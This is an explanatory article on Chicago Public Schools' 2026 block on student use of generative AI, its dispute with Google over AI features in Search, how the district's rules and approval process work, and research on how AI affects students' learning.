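# Chicago Public Schools' block on student use of generative AI, and its conflict with Google over Search

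## The district, its Google products and the AI features in dispute

Chicago Public Schools (CPS), the public school district of Chicago, Illinois, kept its students from using generative AI (software that produces text, images or sound on request) during 2026. In November it was still blocking these tools on student accounts, according to CBS News' *Chicago Public Schools blocks generative AI on student account as Google threatens*. The block covers ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini. CPS also depends on Google for much of the software its students use every day. In November 2026 Google announced that schools could have Google Search with its AI features or not at all. This put the district in a difficult position, because Google now often places an AI-written answer above its list of links and offers schools no setting to remove only the answer.

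### The school district

CPS had 304,687 students on the twentieth day of the 2026–27 school year, when the district normally takes its official count. That was 11,537 fewer than a year before, according to WTTW News' *CPS Enrollment Drops by 11K Students Amid Questions Over Possible Future School* (2026), and down from 420,925 in 2005–06. But Chicago again became the third-largest school district in the United States, because enrollment in Miami-Dade County, Florida, fell even further. The two larger districts, New York City and Los Angeles, both announced their own restrictions on student use of generative AI in September 2026.

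Chicago Public Schools' budget for fiscal year 2027 lists 626 schools. The district runs 520 of them, and independent operators run the rest: 99 charter schools, five contract schools and two programs for students expelled from other schools for violence. Charter schools taught 48,895 students in 2025–26, roughly 15 percent of the total. The district employs 43,295 people, including 23,027 teachers, according to August 2026 figures in its *Stats and Facts*.

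Macquline King runs the district as superintendent and chief executive officer. Ed Wagner, the chief information officer, heads the office that maintains the district's web filters. Both work under the Chicago Board of Education, whose makeup changed during the dispute. In 2026, some board members had been elected in 2024 and the rest were appointed. All 21 seats were up for election on November 3, 2026, according to Ballotpedia's *Chicago Public Schools, Illinois*, and voters chose every member for the first time. The new board takes office in January 2027. *Parents Push Limits on AI, Screens* (Kelleher, 2026) identifies Jessica Biggs as its incoming president. At least 11 of the winners had signed a pledge to support a three-year halt to generative AI in the district, according to *Chicago parents protest Google's AI school policy* (Eng, 2026).

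### What schools get from Google

Schools that use Google's education products usually use several together. Chromebooks are low-cost laptops on which students do most of their work in Google's Chrome browser. Teachers post assignments and materials on Google Classroom, a learning management system, and students hand in their work there. Students write in Google Docs and exchange messages in Gmail. They log in to all of these with one student account, which the school creates and its technology staff control.

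Google divides the services behind that login into two groups. Core services, including Classroom, Docs and Gmail, make up its education package, Workspace for Education. Google treats its other products as additional services, which administrators can enable or disable one at a time, with parental consent, according to its guide to AI in education. Google's companion guide for guardians lists Search, Maps and the Play app store as examples. Search appears under "Search and Assistant" in an administrator's list of additional services, according to Google's *History and Personalization in Search services for Workspace for Education users*. Because of this grouping, Chicago students can lose Search but keep Classroom and Docs.

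Administrators can turn Search and the Gemini chatbot on or off separately, but The Next Web reported in the summer of 2026 that Google offered no way to disable the AI inside Search without blocking Search itself. The closest existing control is SafeSearch, which administrators can enforce on school accounts to filter or blur explicit material. eWeek's *Google Disputes Child-Safety Report on AI Search as Control Gap Persists* points out that Google does not describe SafeSearch as a way to turn off generated answers. A district that wants the links without the AI therefore has to use its own web filter or a browser add-on. Fairfax County, Virginia, developed browser plug-ins that remove the AI summaries from students' results.

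Much also depends on Google's default settings. In August 2026 Google turned on a Gemini tab in Classroom for many students under 18. Until then the tab had been on by default only for adult students. The change affected schools that had already given students the Gemini app or Gemini Notebook, according to Torney, in *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools*. Torney heads AI assessments at the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, a child-safety group that has criticized Google's products. He noted that several administrators had told *The New York Times* they learned of the change only afterward. Google responded that a June blog post had given schools time to prepare and that administrators could turn Gemini off at any time, Education Week (2026) reported. Both accounts can be true, since some administrators may not have seen the post.

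In November Google announced that it would reverse the default for student accounts in K-12 schools (kindergarten through twelfth grade). Gemini, Gemini Notebook, Gemini in Classroom and Search will all be off until an administrator turns them on, according to the announcement quoted in *Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools* (Schwartz, 2026). Google promised schools more details in the coming months. The change is due to start in January 2027, according to *New AI ‘Ultimatum’ Sparks Concern Over Google’s Power in California Schools* (LA School Report, 2026). Chicago's new board takes office the same month.

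American schools would find it hard to stop using Google altogether. Google is the dominant provider of education technology in American classrooms, and its Chromebooks are the most widely used student laptops, according to *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* (Ortutay, Gecker and Mumphrey, 2026). The Los Angeles district, which also uses Google's products, enrolls half a million students. Eng reports that CPS has built Google's technology deeply into its infrastructure, and that Google's move "appeared aimed at leveraging that dependence."

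Search is probably the easiest of the district's Google products to replace. Jack Kelanic, the chief information officer of the Los Angeles district, told a school board committee in November, "We can change the default search engine literally overnight." Moving several hundred thousand student accounts and years of coursework to another company would be a much larger job, as would replacing the laptops, but Google's announcement does not affect either. Students and teachers use Google Search every day for research and assignments, so a district that gives it up has to find another search engine with results suitable for children and without AI answers.

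### Gemini, AI Overviews and AI Mode

Generative AI composes new answers, whereas a conventional search engine finds and ranks pages that other people have written. Developers train a generative model on very large amounts of text, images or sound, and the model produces its output piece by piece, following patterns in that material. CPS's block applies to generative AI but not to everything called AI. Eng notes that the district uses at least one AI-assisted reading program.

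Students can encounter Google's generative AI in the Gemini chatbot, AI Overviews and AI Mode. News reports often don't distinguish between the three, partly because Google uses the name Gemini for both the chatbot and the family of AI models behind it. Google also uses Gemini models in Search, and The Next Web reported that AI Mode runs on them. A school that turns off "Gemini" on its student accounts removes the chatbot, but its students can still get answers from a Gemini model when they search.

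To use the chatbot, students have to open the Gemini app or the Gemini tab in Google Classroom. The tab offers help with schoolwork and makes quizzes, study guides, flashcards and images. Google told *The New York Times* that students would also be able to ask it about materials and assignments their teachers had posted. Google's *Building AI tailored for education, with educators in the lead* describes a control that lets teachers limit the chatbot during a lesson by locking students' devices to Guided Learning, a mode meant to lead students through a problem in steps.

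AI Overviews appear without the student choosing to use AI. If a seventh grader on a Chromebook types "causes of the Dust Bowl" into Google, an AI Overview may appear above the ordinary links. It is a short summary that Google's software has put together from several websites. Google produces one for many searches, but not all. Three quarters of American children aged 9 to 17 use AI summaries in search results, according to a Common Sense Media survey cited in *Google's AI search features pose 'unacceptable risk' to children, new report finds* (Grabenstein, 2026).

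AI Mode is a separate tab on the same page, next to "News", "Images" and "Videos". It works much like a chatbot, giving written answers and keeping track of the conversation as the student asks more questions. Google launched it in 2025 and made it available to education accounts from the start. The seventh grader does not have to find the tab, because asking a follow-up question to the AI Overview opens AI Mode. Blocking the Gemini app therefore solves only part of the problem for a district like Chicago, since a student can go from an ordinary search to a conversation with an AI without opening Gemini.

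Individual users can avoid the AI summaries in two ways, but only one search at a time. Adding "-ai" to a query suppresses the AI response. Choosing the "Web" filter limits the page to links, but the filter is in a submenu that appears only after the search, when the AI Overview is already on the screen. Neither method helps a school much, because students would have to choose to avoid the AI every time they search.

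In July 2026 Grabenstein reported that neither AI Overviews nor AI Mode could be disabled. This turned out to overstate the limits on what a district can do. Kelanic said in November that Los Angeles had disabled AI Mode on student devices at the start of the school year, while leaving it on for staff. AI Overviews disappeared from the student devices in mid-November. Ortutay and colleagues think the district probably used another company's software to remove them, which would fit with Google not offering a switch to turn them off.

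The difference between the chatbot and the features in Search also explains some of the confusion over Google's November announcement. According to early reports, Google would take Search away from any school that refused AI products such as Gemini. Google then said on X that schools could turn off Gemini and Gemini Notebook and still use Search, but that AI Mode and AI Overviews would stay in it. LA School Report called this a clarification, and Eng called it a retreat. Either way, the remaining disagreement between Google and the schools is about the AI in Search.

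Google's vice president for education announced in *Designing responsible AI for learning* (Phillips, 2026) that Google would bring Guided Learning to Search as well as to Classroom. When Google's systems recognize certain kinds of homework question, Search is to take the student through the problem without giving the finished answer. Google planned to begin with a pilot in selected US schools in late November. Guided Learning changes how the AI in Search responds to a student, but it does not give schools a version of Search without AI.

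### Chronology, May to December 2026

- **May 26:** The filing deadline passes for candidates for all 21 seats on the Chicago Board of Education.
- **June:** Google announces that it will make Gemini in Classroom available to students of all ages.
- **August 14:** *The New York Times* reports that Google has turned Gemini on by default for many K-12 student accounts.
- **August 24:** Axios reports that CPS has scrapped a plan to use Gemini in high school classrooms.
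- **September:** New York City and Los Angeles announce one-year moratoriums on student use of generative AI.
- **November 3:** Google publishes its new terms for schools; Chicago elects its full school board on the same day.
- **November 16:** AI Overviews are gone from Google Search on Los Angeles students' school devices.
- **December 3:** Wagner tells a Chicago board committee that CPS will filter AI summaries out of Google Search.

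## How the block works

CPS keeps generative AI from students through a written rule, a block on its school network and the settings of student accounts. It makes exceptions for software it has approved and for some pilots. Each control covers different products, and in early December 2026 none yet removed the AI answers from Google Search.

### The rule, the network and the accounts

Chicago Public Schools (CPS) tells teachers on its web page *Student Access to Generative AI* that "students do not currently have direct access to generative AI at school", because it thinks the companies behind the popular chatbots have not yet built adequate safeguards. The page is part of the *Instructional GenAI Playbook*, a guide for teachers that supplements the district's general AI Guidebook.

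CPS says the rule applies "currently" and does not present it as permanent. The vision statement in its Playbook describes students communicating with AI tools, judging the output and using AI to help with research. The rule also covers only "direct" use by students, so teachers may use generative AI in front of a class, and students may suggest what to type.

CPS blocks outside companies' generative AI products on its network unless it has approved them, according to Chicago Public Schools' *AI Tools*. It doesn't distinguish there between students and staff, so a teacher who tries to open an unapproved chatbot at school should be blocked too.

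CPS has approved Gemini for staff, so blocking it across the district's whole network would also cut off teachers. Administrators can instead leave the chatbot switched off on student accounts and on for employees. CPS considered switching it on for high school students in 2026 but decided against it in May.

Account settings protect students only if someone keeps checking them. Torney objected that Google leaves school technology staff to notice when it adds features to student accounts. The new Gemini default of August 2026 probably did not affect Chicago, because the district had not already given students the chatbot, but a later change could still take effect before the district notices.

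### One student, four attempts

Suppose a tenth grader in class logs in to a school Chromebook with a student account and tries ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and an ordinary Google search.

The network block should stop ChatGPT, which CPS has not approved as a separate product. OpenAI's terms set a minimum age of 13 and would allow a tenth grader to use ChatGPT with a parent's consent, but that consent does not replace CPS approval.

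The network block should stop Claude too. Chicago Public Schools' *AI General Guidance for All Stakeholders* lists 18 as Anthropic's minimum age for using Claude, so the student would not be allowed an account even if CPS lifted its block.

Teachers can use Gemini on the same network as students, but CPS has not turned it on for student accounts. The district's list shows no minimum age set by Google, though Google requires parental consent for students under 18. If CPS later arranged a rollout with one school, it could turn Gemini on for students there without changing anything for the rest of the district.

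CPS allows students to use Google Search, which shows an AI Overview on the same page as the links. The rule against direct access arguably covers the summary, but a student may read it before thinking about any rule. Wagner told a board committee on December 3 that his office would update its filters that night and test them for a week before using them across the district, Kelleher reported. Until then, students blocked from three chatbots could still get answers from one of Google's AI models through Search.

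A rule does little here without a technical control. The Los Angeles district at first told students not to interact with the AI summaries, but Klein (2026) pointed out in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* that students can't easily "unsee" an answer already on the screen.

### Approved tools and pilots

The district's guidance on exceptions to the block is inconsistent. Chicago Public Schools' *AI Guidance for Students* allows students to use generative AI tools if the tools suit their age, the district has approved them and a teacher gives permission. It suggests using AI to brainstorm, make practice questions and get feedback on a first draft. It also recommends Gemini Deep Research for gathering and summarizing sources, although Deep Research is part of the Gemini chatbot, which the district keeps off student accounts.

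The two pages are consistent if "direct access" means access to general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. CPS would then deny students those chatbots, but a teacher could still assign a classroom program that includes some generative AI. This fits the district's practice, since CPS uses an AI-assisted reading tool called Amira in elementary schools. But CPS does not explain the distinction on either page, and a student or parent who read only one of them would misunderstand the rules.

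A simpler explanation seems to be that Chicago Public Schools (CPS) revised its old advice without checking it against the newer rule. Much of the student page repeats the district's *AI Guidebook* (2024), which CPS wrote when it expected students to use these tools more freely. CPS has since made small changes. It now recommends AI as an "interactive study tool" instead of an "interactive tutor", and Gemini Deep Research has replaced Perplexity, an AI search engine.

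Pilots are the other exception, though most of them give AI tools to teachers. Chicago Public Schools' *Active Generative AI Pilots* lists five, including one of Google's Gemini tools. Parlay generates topics and follow-up questions for class discussions. Brisk helps teachers and curriculum designers give feedback, including to a whole class at once. With Scratch Encore, a set of computer science lessons from the University of Chicago, teachers can use AI to change a lesson's theme to fit another subject or their own community.

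PASTA, a science project with several universities, affects students more directly. It uses AI to score their open-ended answers and to sort the students into groups for reteaching, and they don't have to converse with an AI. The block mainly controls which tools students can operate, so it is a poor measure of how much AI influences their schooling.

Parents can also opt their child out of a particular approved tool. Chicago Public Schools' *AI Guidance for Families* leaves the process to individual schools, which are supposed to tell families what tools they use and how to opt out. The 2024 guidebook confusingly required parents to "consent" through opt-out procedures. CPS has since dropped the word, but an opt-out form alone still wouldn't provide the parental consent that some AI companies require.

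### What teachers may use and show

Employees can use three general-purpose AI products. Gemini is the district's approved chatbot, which staff can use on its own or inside Google's office programs. Gemini Notebook, formerly NotebookLM, answers questions using documents the user supplies and turns them into study guides or podcasts. Microsoft Copilot gives staff access to OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude Opus models under the district's agreement with Microsoft.

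Chicago teachers can therefore use a Claude model at work through Copilot, even though the network block covers Claude itself. This is allowed because the district's privacy agreement covers Copilot. Employees have to sign in through Microsoft, because the agreement doesn't cover personal accounts, even those created with a CPS email address. CPS has also built its own chatbots, called CPS Assist, for its transportation, human resources and technology departments.

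Chicago Public Schools' *AI Guidance for Educators and Staff* allows staff to put confidential information, including student records, only into tools with an approved privacy agreement. This is looser than the 2024 guidebook, which told them never to enter such information into generative AI. Staff who use AI with students must also monitor how the students use it, report misuse to the principal or a designee, and have another activity ready for children whose families object.

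In class, the teacher usually operates the AI while students watch and direct. A teacher can set up Gemini to answer as a character from a novel, put the conversation on a screen and type in the students' interview questions. The class then discusses the answers. CPS also suggests that teachers generate pictures to go with a text, or enter students' remaining questions into Gemini Notebook before a test.

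Other lessons need no computer. CPS points teachers of grades 6 to 8 to activities from Northwestern University that use paper, string and glue, and teachers of grades 4 to 12 to a 45-minute lesson on machine learning from The Tech, a science center in California. It also asks teachers to be open about their own use of AI, for example by labeling an AI-generated image or printing the prompt as a footnote on a worksheet.

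### How a product gets approved

An English teacher who wants to use an app that comments on students' drafts, and that runs on Google's Gemini models, first has to check whether Gemini, Copilot or one of the district's own tools would do the job. If not, the teacher next checks the EdTech Catalog, the district's list of classroom software. CPS says it lists every generative AI product it knows of there, with its approval status, and updates the catalog each July. The catalog also includes products that failed the approval process, so that teachers don't propose them again.

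If an app isn't already approved, the company behind it has to apply through CPS's annual EdTech Request for Qualifications. The district's *AI Guidance for Vendors* requires the company to document how it collects, stores, uses and protects data, and says it should be ready to explain any age limits. The tool must meet the district's privacy and security standards before students can use it or anyone can use it with student data.

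The district's agreement with Google does not cover how another company's app handles student data, even if the app uses Google's models. Chicago Public Schools' *AI Essentials Deep Dive* compares the model to an engine and the product to a car: the district may have a contract with the engine's maker and still know nothing about what the carmaker does with student data. The app company needs explicit permission to use the data to adjust its own tool or to pass it to the model's maker for that purpose.

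The company then needs a contract and a data-sharing agreement with CPS. According to the district, companies with approved tools promise not to store data from users' interactions or train their models on it. The storage promise is harder to take literally than the training one, because CPS also tells users that its agreements allow chatbots to remember earlier conversations, which requires storing some data.

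CPS warns that approval can take up to a year and a half. Part of the delay arises because a company that misses one annual round has to wait for the next. A teacher who proposes an app mid-year for a class of juniors might not get it until those students have graduated. AI products also change quickly enough that a company could replace the model inside its app before CPS finishes its review.

CPS warns that approval for its catalog shows that a tool meets its standards for privacy, security and confidentiality, but not that it meets academic standards for accuracy, bias or fairness. Badges next to the entries mark tools that may not meet the academic standards.

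If the teacher's school wants to pilot the app, the Instructional Practice AI Operating Committee reviews the proposal separately. The committee looks at who would take part, what data the school would collect, how the school would support students and how it would measure success. It also compares the proposal with the district's strategic plan. If the committee approves the pilot, it divides the test into three phases and assesses the results after each. At the end, it makes a recommendation to the AI Steering Committee.

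The steering committee meets every two weeks and has working groups on risk, technical development and AI literacy. Chicago Public Schools' *Governance* lists 27 members, most of them central-office managers. The members include Wagner, the district's heads of network services and information security, and the lead engineer for its Chrome devices. Two principals and an assistant principal represent schools. Nobody on the list has the title of teacher, and there are no parents or students. An earlier district list had 23 members, including an assistant general counsel who is not on the current one.

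### State law and guidance

Much of this procedure comes from the Student Online Personal Protection Act (SOPPA), an Illinois law on the data that companies collect from schoolchildren through educational software. SOPPA requires a school district to have a written agreement with a company before giving it student data, and to publish a list of the companies it has agreements with. The companies may not sell the data or use it to target advertising at students. CPS applies the law by reviewing all educational technology, with or without AI, and listing approved products in the EdTech Catalog. Two federal laws on children's privacy, FERPA and COPPA, also apply.

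SOPPA regulates what companies do with student data, which is why a teacher can't simply sign a class up for a new chatbot. The law does not ban generative AI in schools, and CPS itself decided not to give students direct access to Gemini.

The state has left the decision to districts too. A 2025 law, Public Act 104-0399, required the Illinois State Board of Education to write guidance on AI in schools. The board sent the guidance to the governor and legislators on June 30, 2026 and released it to the public on July 9. The board's *ISBE Releases Statewide Guidance on Artificial Intelligence in Schools* (2026) states that the guidance creates no statewide mandates for AI in the classroom. Districts can choose whether to use its model policies and case studies.

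The Illinois State Board of Education's *Artificial Intelligence Guidance* (2026) treats the teacher-student relationship as the center of schooling and AI as a way to support it. It recommends that schools agree on a purpose before they use a tool, and it gives separate examples for different grade levels because a uniform approach may not suit children of different ages. Chicago's current rule doesn't distinguish by grade, so first graders and high school seniors both lack direct access. But a district could follow the guidance and still choose a strict policy, since the state board wants purpose and use "locally determined". CPS has pointed out that the guidance refers to the district's AI Guidebook as a model, according to Chalkbeat's *Should Chicago’s school board ban AI for three years?* (2026).

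### When the block began

There seems to have been no single decision to block generative AI. Neither the district's guidance nor the news coverage cites a board vote or a dated order. Seminera (2026) wrote in *Google warned school districts about disabling AI mode for its search engine* on November 11, 2026, that CPS had "recently blocked" student access, and linked to the CBS News report. That report said CPS "is blocking" the tools, which could describe an old block or a new one.

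The block on Gemini, at least, predated November. CPS told Chalkbeat that a small group of educators had tested the chatbot without letting students use it, and that the district paused its plan for high school students in May. Students therefore had no general access to Gemini through their accounts before or after May. The word "recently" may reflect when reporters began to ask about the subject.

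The web page with the rule has no date, but it mentions Nano Banana, an image generator that Google released in August 2025, so its current wording must be more recent than that. The district may have followed the rule before writing it down in this form.

Some parts of the block date back to at least July 2024, when CPS published a guidebook that limited students to approved tools, required a teacher's permission to use AI on assignments, and reserved the district's right to monitor AI use on its devices and networks. CPS issued these rules under the board's existing Information Security Policy, which may be why the board did not need to vote separately on AI.

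The 2024 guidebook was much more welcoming to student use. CPS wrote that it was "committed to fully integrating GenAI for the 2025–2026 school year." It proposed that middle school students work with AI under a teacher's supervision and that high school students use it independently to get comments on essays or explore advanced mathematics. It also suggested unsupervised use in science research projects. These proposals were hard to reconcile with the age limits in the same document, which listed Claude, Gemini and Copilot as closed to anyone under 18. Google later changed its limit, and CPS now lists Gemini as open to younger students with parental consent.

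CPS made its main decision of 2026 in May, when it chose to leave Gemini switched off for high school students and began to consider rollouts one school at a time, as Eng (2026) reported in *CPS scraps Google Gemini plan for high schoolers this year*. Late in the year, it also decided to filter AI summaries out of Search. Eng noted in November that CPS had not adopted a formal moratorium like those announced in New York and Los Angeles. This makes the Chicago block easier to undo, since the administration could apparently relax it by changing its guidance and a few account settings.

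### What the block cannot reach

Chicago Public Schools' AI rules cover more than its network block does. According to the district's *Mission, Vision, & Purpose*, its guidance applies to AI use for CPS-related tasks inside and outside the classroom, on any device. A student who writes a history essay with ChatGPT on a family computer, without the teacher's permission, is breaking the rules. But the block does not cover the family's internet connection, and CPS does not control the student's personal accounts.

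At home, the district depends on teachers to notice AI use and on students to be honest about it. Students must cite any generative AI they use and explain how they used it, and not doing so violates the Student Code of Conduct. Schools handle each case separately. They normally hear the student's side and try to reach the parents before deciding on a penalty. Software that claims to detect AI writing is not much help. CPS warned in 2024 that it often flags honest work, and that students still learning English are especially likely to be wrongly accused.

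AI inside other software creates a different problem. Klein cites Canva and PowerPoint, which can use generative AI to design slides, and translation and read-aloud programs that some students need to follow a lesson. Ordinary websites may also contain unlabeled AI-written text. The EdTech Catalog helps with programs the district reviews, but a company may add an AI feature to a product schools have used for years.

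Victor Lee, a professor of education at Stanford University, told Klein that it may be impossible to turn off generative AI for a whole school. He thinks districts that announce a ban probably mean chatbots and tools that write essays or solve math problems for students, which describes Chicago's block reasonably well. Lee also expects odd cases in which a teacher or parent asks about a program that the policy's writers hadn't considered.

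Kelly Clancy, a New York City parent who leads a group urging caution about AI in schools, called it "a lazy argument" that schools shouldn't try to limit AI because it is everywhere. Clancy has a point, since a district can keep chatbots off student accounts without first dealing with every AI feature in PowerPoint. Meg Leta Jones, a Georgetown University professor who studies technology and families, also thinks districts can turn off the most problematic features that students use.

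## Why the district keeps generative AI from students

Chicago Public Schools (CPS) gives its main reasons on its web page for teachers about the rule. It calls the "cognitive and socioemotional risks" of student use "rightfully concerning". It adds that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have yet to build safety limits into their chatbots that meet its expectations for student safety and "equitable use". CPS cites no research there and does not explain what would meet those expectations.

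Chicago Public Schools separately cites privacy and legal risk in explaining its network block. It says that fast-changing AI products have created "significant data security and legal complexities", and that it blocks unapproved ones to protect the district and reduce risk. These reasons apply to adults as much as to children.

When reporters asked, CPS put more weight on thinking skills. In August a spokesperson said that the district welcomed AI "while safeguarding the development of students' foundational skills and critical thinking", according to FOX Chicago's *Parent group pushes for tighter AI limits in Chicago schools* (2026). In a statement to Chalkbeat, CPS also cited student data privacy. The August statement makes CPS administrators and teachers responsible for providing guardrails, whereas the web page gives that responsibility to the companies.

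In the autumn, officials mostly described how the district was responding. In November a spokesperson told Seminera that CPS was looking for ways to "independently suppress" AI Overviews. In December Wagner told a board committee that the district was working on a policy with the Council of the Great City Schools, an association of large urban districts, Kelleher reported.

### Harm to learning

The cognitive risk is that students let a chatbot do work they need to do themselves to learn. In an NPR/Ipsos poll, 55 percent of teachers said students mostly use AI as a shortcut to avoid work, and 54 percent said it makes critical thinking harder to build, according to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom*. The poll measures teachers' opinions, but results from experiments are more mixed.

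Bastani and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4 with about 1,000 students in Turkish high school mathematics classes. Compared with students who had no AI, those with an unrestricted assistant did 48 percent better during practice but 17 percent worse on a later exam without it, as Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues summarize in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026). Another group practiced with a version that gave hints prepared by teachers instead of solutions, which reduced the loss. But *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) cautions that the experiment did not show that this group learned more than students who had no AI.

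Rismanchian and colleagues looked for a similar effect in ordinary schoolwork. They used ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics program owned by McGraw Hill, which employs four of the five authors. A student can paste an ALEKS word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer. Graph problems are harder to give to a chatbot, because the student has to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen. If students had become faster at mathematics, their times should have fallen on both kinds of problem.

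The time students spent on graph problems stayed stable. Eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, high school students were spending 31 percent less time on word problems, relative to graph problems. The drop was 9 percent in middle school, and there was no detectable change in fifth grade. Younger children may just have had less chance to use AI, so the fifth-grade result doesn't show that it is harmless to them.

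The researchers then checked what students remembered, using 6,698 answers from supervised college placement tests. The odds of a correct answer on word problems fell by 25 percent relative to graph problems. If 60 percent of students had answered a question correctly before, about 53 percent would do so now. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from a 2 percent fall to a 44 percent fall. In unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85 percent, which is hard to explain unless students were getting help from AI.

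This is good evidence that AI has changed how older students study, although the researchers did not observe anyone using a chatbot. It is weaker evidence for blocking AI on a school network. Much of the lost study time was probably at home, where the block doesn't apply, and students' response times did not fall in supervised tests. The study better supports having students do more of their work supervised by a teacher.

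Some of the harm may come from students giving up sooner. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports an experiment in which 354 people solved fraction problems. The researchers randomly gave 191 of them an AI assistant, which would supply a solution if they typed "answer?", and then removed it without warning. On three further problems, the people who had used the assistant did worse than the others and skipped problems more often, which was the study's measure of persistence. Three problems at the end of one session can't show whether the effect lasts, and the surprise of losing the assistant may explain part of it.

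Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that access to AI helped students learn. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Some could use ChatGPT or any other AI tool, and the rest could not. All then took a test without help. The students without AI averaged 56.3 percent, and those with it scored 7.2 percentage points higher, a difference of 0.28 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary). A week later the gap was 3.9 points, or 0.21 standard deviations, and the AI group also wrote better essays without help.

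How students used the chatbot seems to have mattered. Most AI users worked with it, mainly by asking for explanations, and did better than the students without AI on both tests. Those who had it write for them handed in better essays that day, but their advantage was gone a week later. They were only 9 percent of the AI users, about a dozen people at most, and had chosen to use it that way, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

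The Middlebury and ALEKS results are compatible. Contractor and Reyes gave both groups the same amount of time in a supervised room, and the groups spent about equally long on the task. AI could help students use that time better, but they had little reason to finish early. A high school student doing homework alone can use the same chatbot to stop after five minutes. Middlebury undergraduates are also older than Chicago's students and probably better prepared than most of them. The chatbot was GPT-4o, which is far weaker than the models of late 2026. Newer models should explain better, but they can also do more of a student's assignment.

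*On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* cites a randomized trial in which physics undergraduates learned more in the short term from a purpose-built AI tutor than from active classroom sessions. But Stanford SCALE's *Schools Ban AI For Students While Teachers Get It Free* reports that a review by Stanford researchers found the strongest results where AI supported human tutors, and much less convincing ones where students had only the AI. In two randomized trials, 40 to 47 percent of students never opened the program, and the rest averaged two to five minutes a week. Chicago's students may therefore be losing less from the block than supporters of AI tutoring assume.

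The district's first reason is well founded for students who get answers from a general chatbot without supervision, but much less certain for students who use one in class, in a lesson their teacher has planned around it.

### Emotional harm

In its general guidance, CPS is more specific about the socioemotional risks. It warns against relying too much on AI for emotional support and says software that simulates friendship cannot replace real relationships. It advises students to treat turning immediately to a chatbot for social support as a warning sign, and to talk to a trusted adult if they are worried. In January 2026, the district's staff training included a session called "AI Chatbots and Friendship", run with Common Sense Media, according to *CPS Tech Tuesday*.

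The most relevant evidence comes from tests of the school version of Gemini. Common Sense Media reported in January 2026 that the chatbot often gave unsuitable answers to children who asked for emotional support (Jiang, 2026, *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students*). It gave a kindergartner and a high school senior much the same response to similar problems, and it tended to miss warning signs of conditions such as psychosis. Common Sense's Youth AI Safety Institute rates the chatbot "High Risk" for children, according to Torney.

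Tests like these show what a chatbot can get wrong, but not how many students ask it for such help or come to harm. Their results also go out of date because Google often changes its models. Research on learning effects is much stronger because it measures what happened to students.

Other features can cause emotional harm even if the chatbot gives no bad advice. The Boulder Valley district in Colorado blocked ChatGPT in March 2026 over its group chats and a planned adult mode, according to Axios' *BVSD blocks ChatGPT over new safety concerns* (2026). Lynn Gershman, the district's academic services director, said group chats could lead to bullying and hate speech, and that the district had no way to monitor them.

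A school block probably does little for a lonely teenager who talks to a chatbot on a phone at night. But if CPS gave that student Gemini on an account it controls, it would be responsible for a weakness that testers had already pointed out. This seems a sound reason for caution even if few students would be affected.

### Guardrails and the companies' age rules

The complaint about weak guardrails is hard to check, because CPS names no test that the companies failed. Other large districts have looked at Gemini and let students use it. Denver blocks ChatGPT but has approved Gemini for students and staff. Its chief information officer, Charles (2026), wrote that Gemini "follows all of our safety and privacy rules". Most Boston students in grade 7 and up can use Gemini, according to Boston Public Schools' *BPS AI Hub*. Miami-Dade offers it to every high school student, according to Google's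 promotional material, *Miami-Dade County Public Schools uses Gemini for Education*.

These approvals show that well-informed administrators disagree with Chicago's judgment, but they don't prove that Gemini is safe for children. The districts that approved it may have set a lower standard or given more weight to the benefits.

Chicago Public Schools also says most educational technology on the market does not meet its curriculum standards without changes. It links this to companies disclosing too little about the prompts and data behind their products for the district to verify what students would be shown. This complaint covers classroom software in general, and it would still apply to a chatbot that never said anything unsafe.

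The web page treats the three companies alike, but their age rules differ widely. The table combines the limits CPS lists with Jiang's account of what each company offered schools in September 2026.

| Chatbot | Rule for minors | What schools can give students |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Nobody under 13; parental consent from 13 to 17 | No district accounts; the teen version runs on personal accounts |
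| Claude (Anthropic) | Nobody under 18 | Nothing; the classroom product is for teachers |
| Gemini (Google) | No minimum age; parental consent under 18 | Access for any grade, through student accounts |

Anthropic bars minors from using Claude, so criticism of Claude's guardrails for children is somewhat irrelevant. CPS could unblock the ChatGPT website, but it would have no student accounts to manage or settings to control. Gemini is the only one of the three that the district could turn on for its students, so the dispute over student access is mostly about Gemini.

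Microsoft's Copilot could be another option. CPS lists it as closed to anyone under 18, but Jiang reports that administrators can turn it on for students 13 and older. Either the district's list is out of date or it describes a different version of the product.

A company's age limit is weak evidence of how safe its chatbot is. Gemini has the loosest limit of the three, yet Common Sense rates it "High Risk." Google has also changed its limit. When it first planned to offer Gemini on school accounts, it restricted the chatbot to teenagers who met a minimum age and left it off until an administrator turned it on, according to Google's *Updates on how we're using AI to support students and educators*. Shameka Joyner, an elementary school principal in North Carolina, told Jiang that schools should consider a student's cognitive ability and academic skills, not just age.

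### Unequal use

CPS does not define "equitable use", which could refer to at least two concerns. One is bias in what the chatbot writes. The district warns elsewhere that AI output can repeat stereotypes from training material, contrary to the district's commitment to diversity and inclusion. The other concern is that some students would get more out of the tools than others.

The research partly supports the second worry. At Middlebury, students with equal access to the same chatbot seem to have learned different amounts depending on what they asked it to do. In the two tutoring trials, close to half the students got nothing from a program that everyone could use. Giving every student an account would therefore not benefit them all equally. Neither result shows whether poorer students would fall behind, which is presumably CPS's main concern.

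Critics of bans think equity is a reason to allow AI in school. Jean-Claude Brizard, who once ran Chicago's schools and now heads Digital Promise, a nonprofit concerned with technology and equity, made this argument about New York's moratorium before all its details were known. He told Education Week (2026) that blocking AI before high school creates an equity problem because children of middle- and upper-income parents will have access to it anyway. His argument applies at least as strongly in Chicago, where the block also covers high schools.

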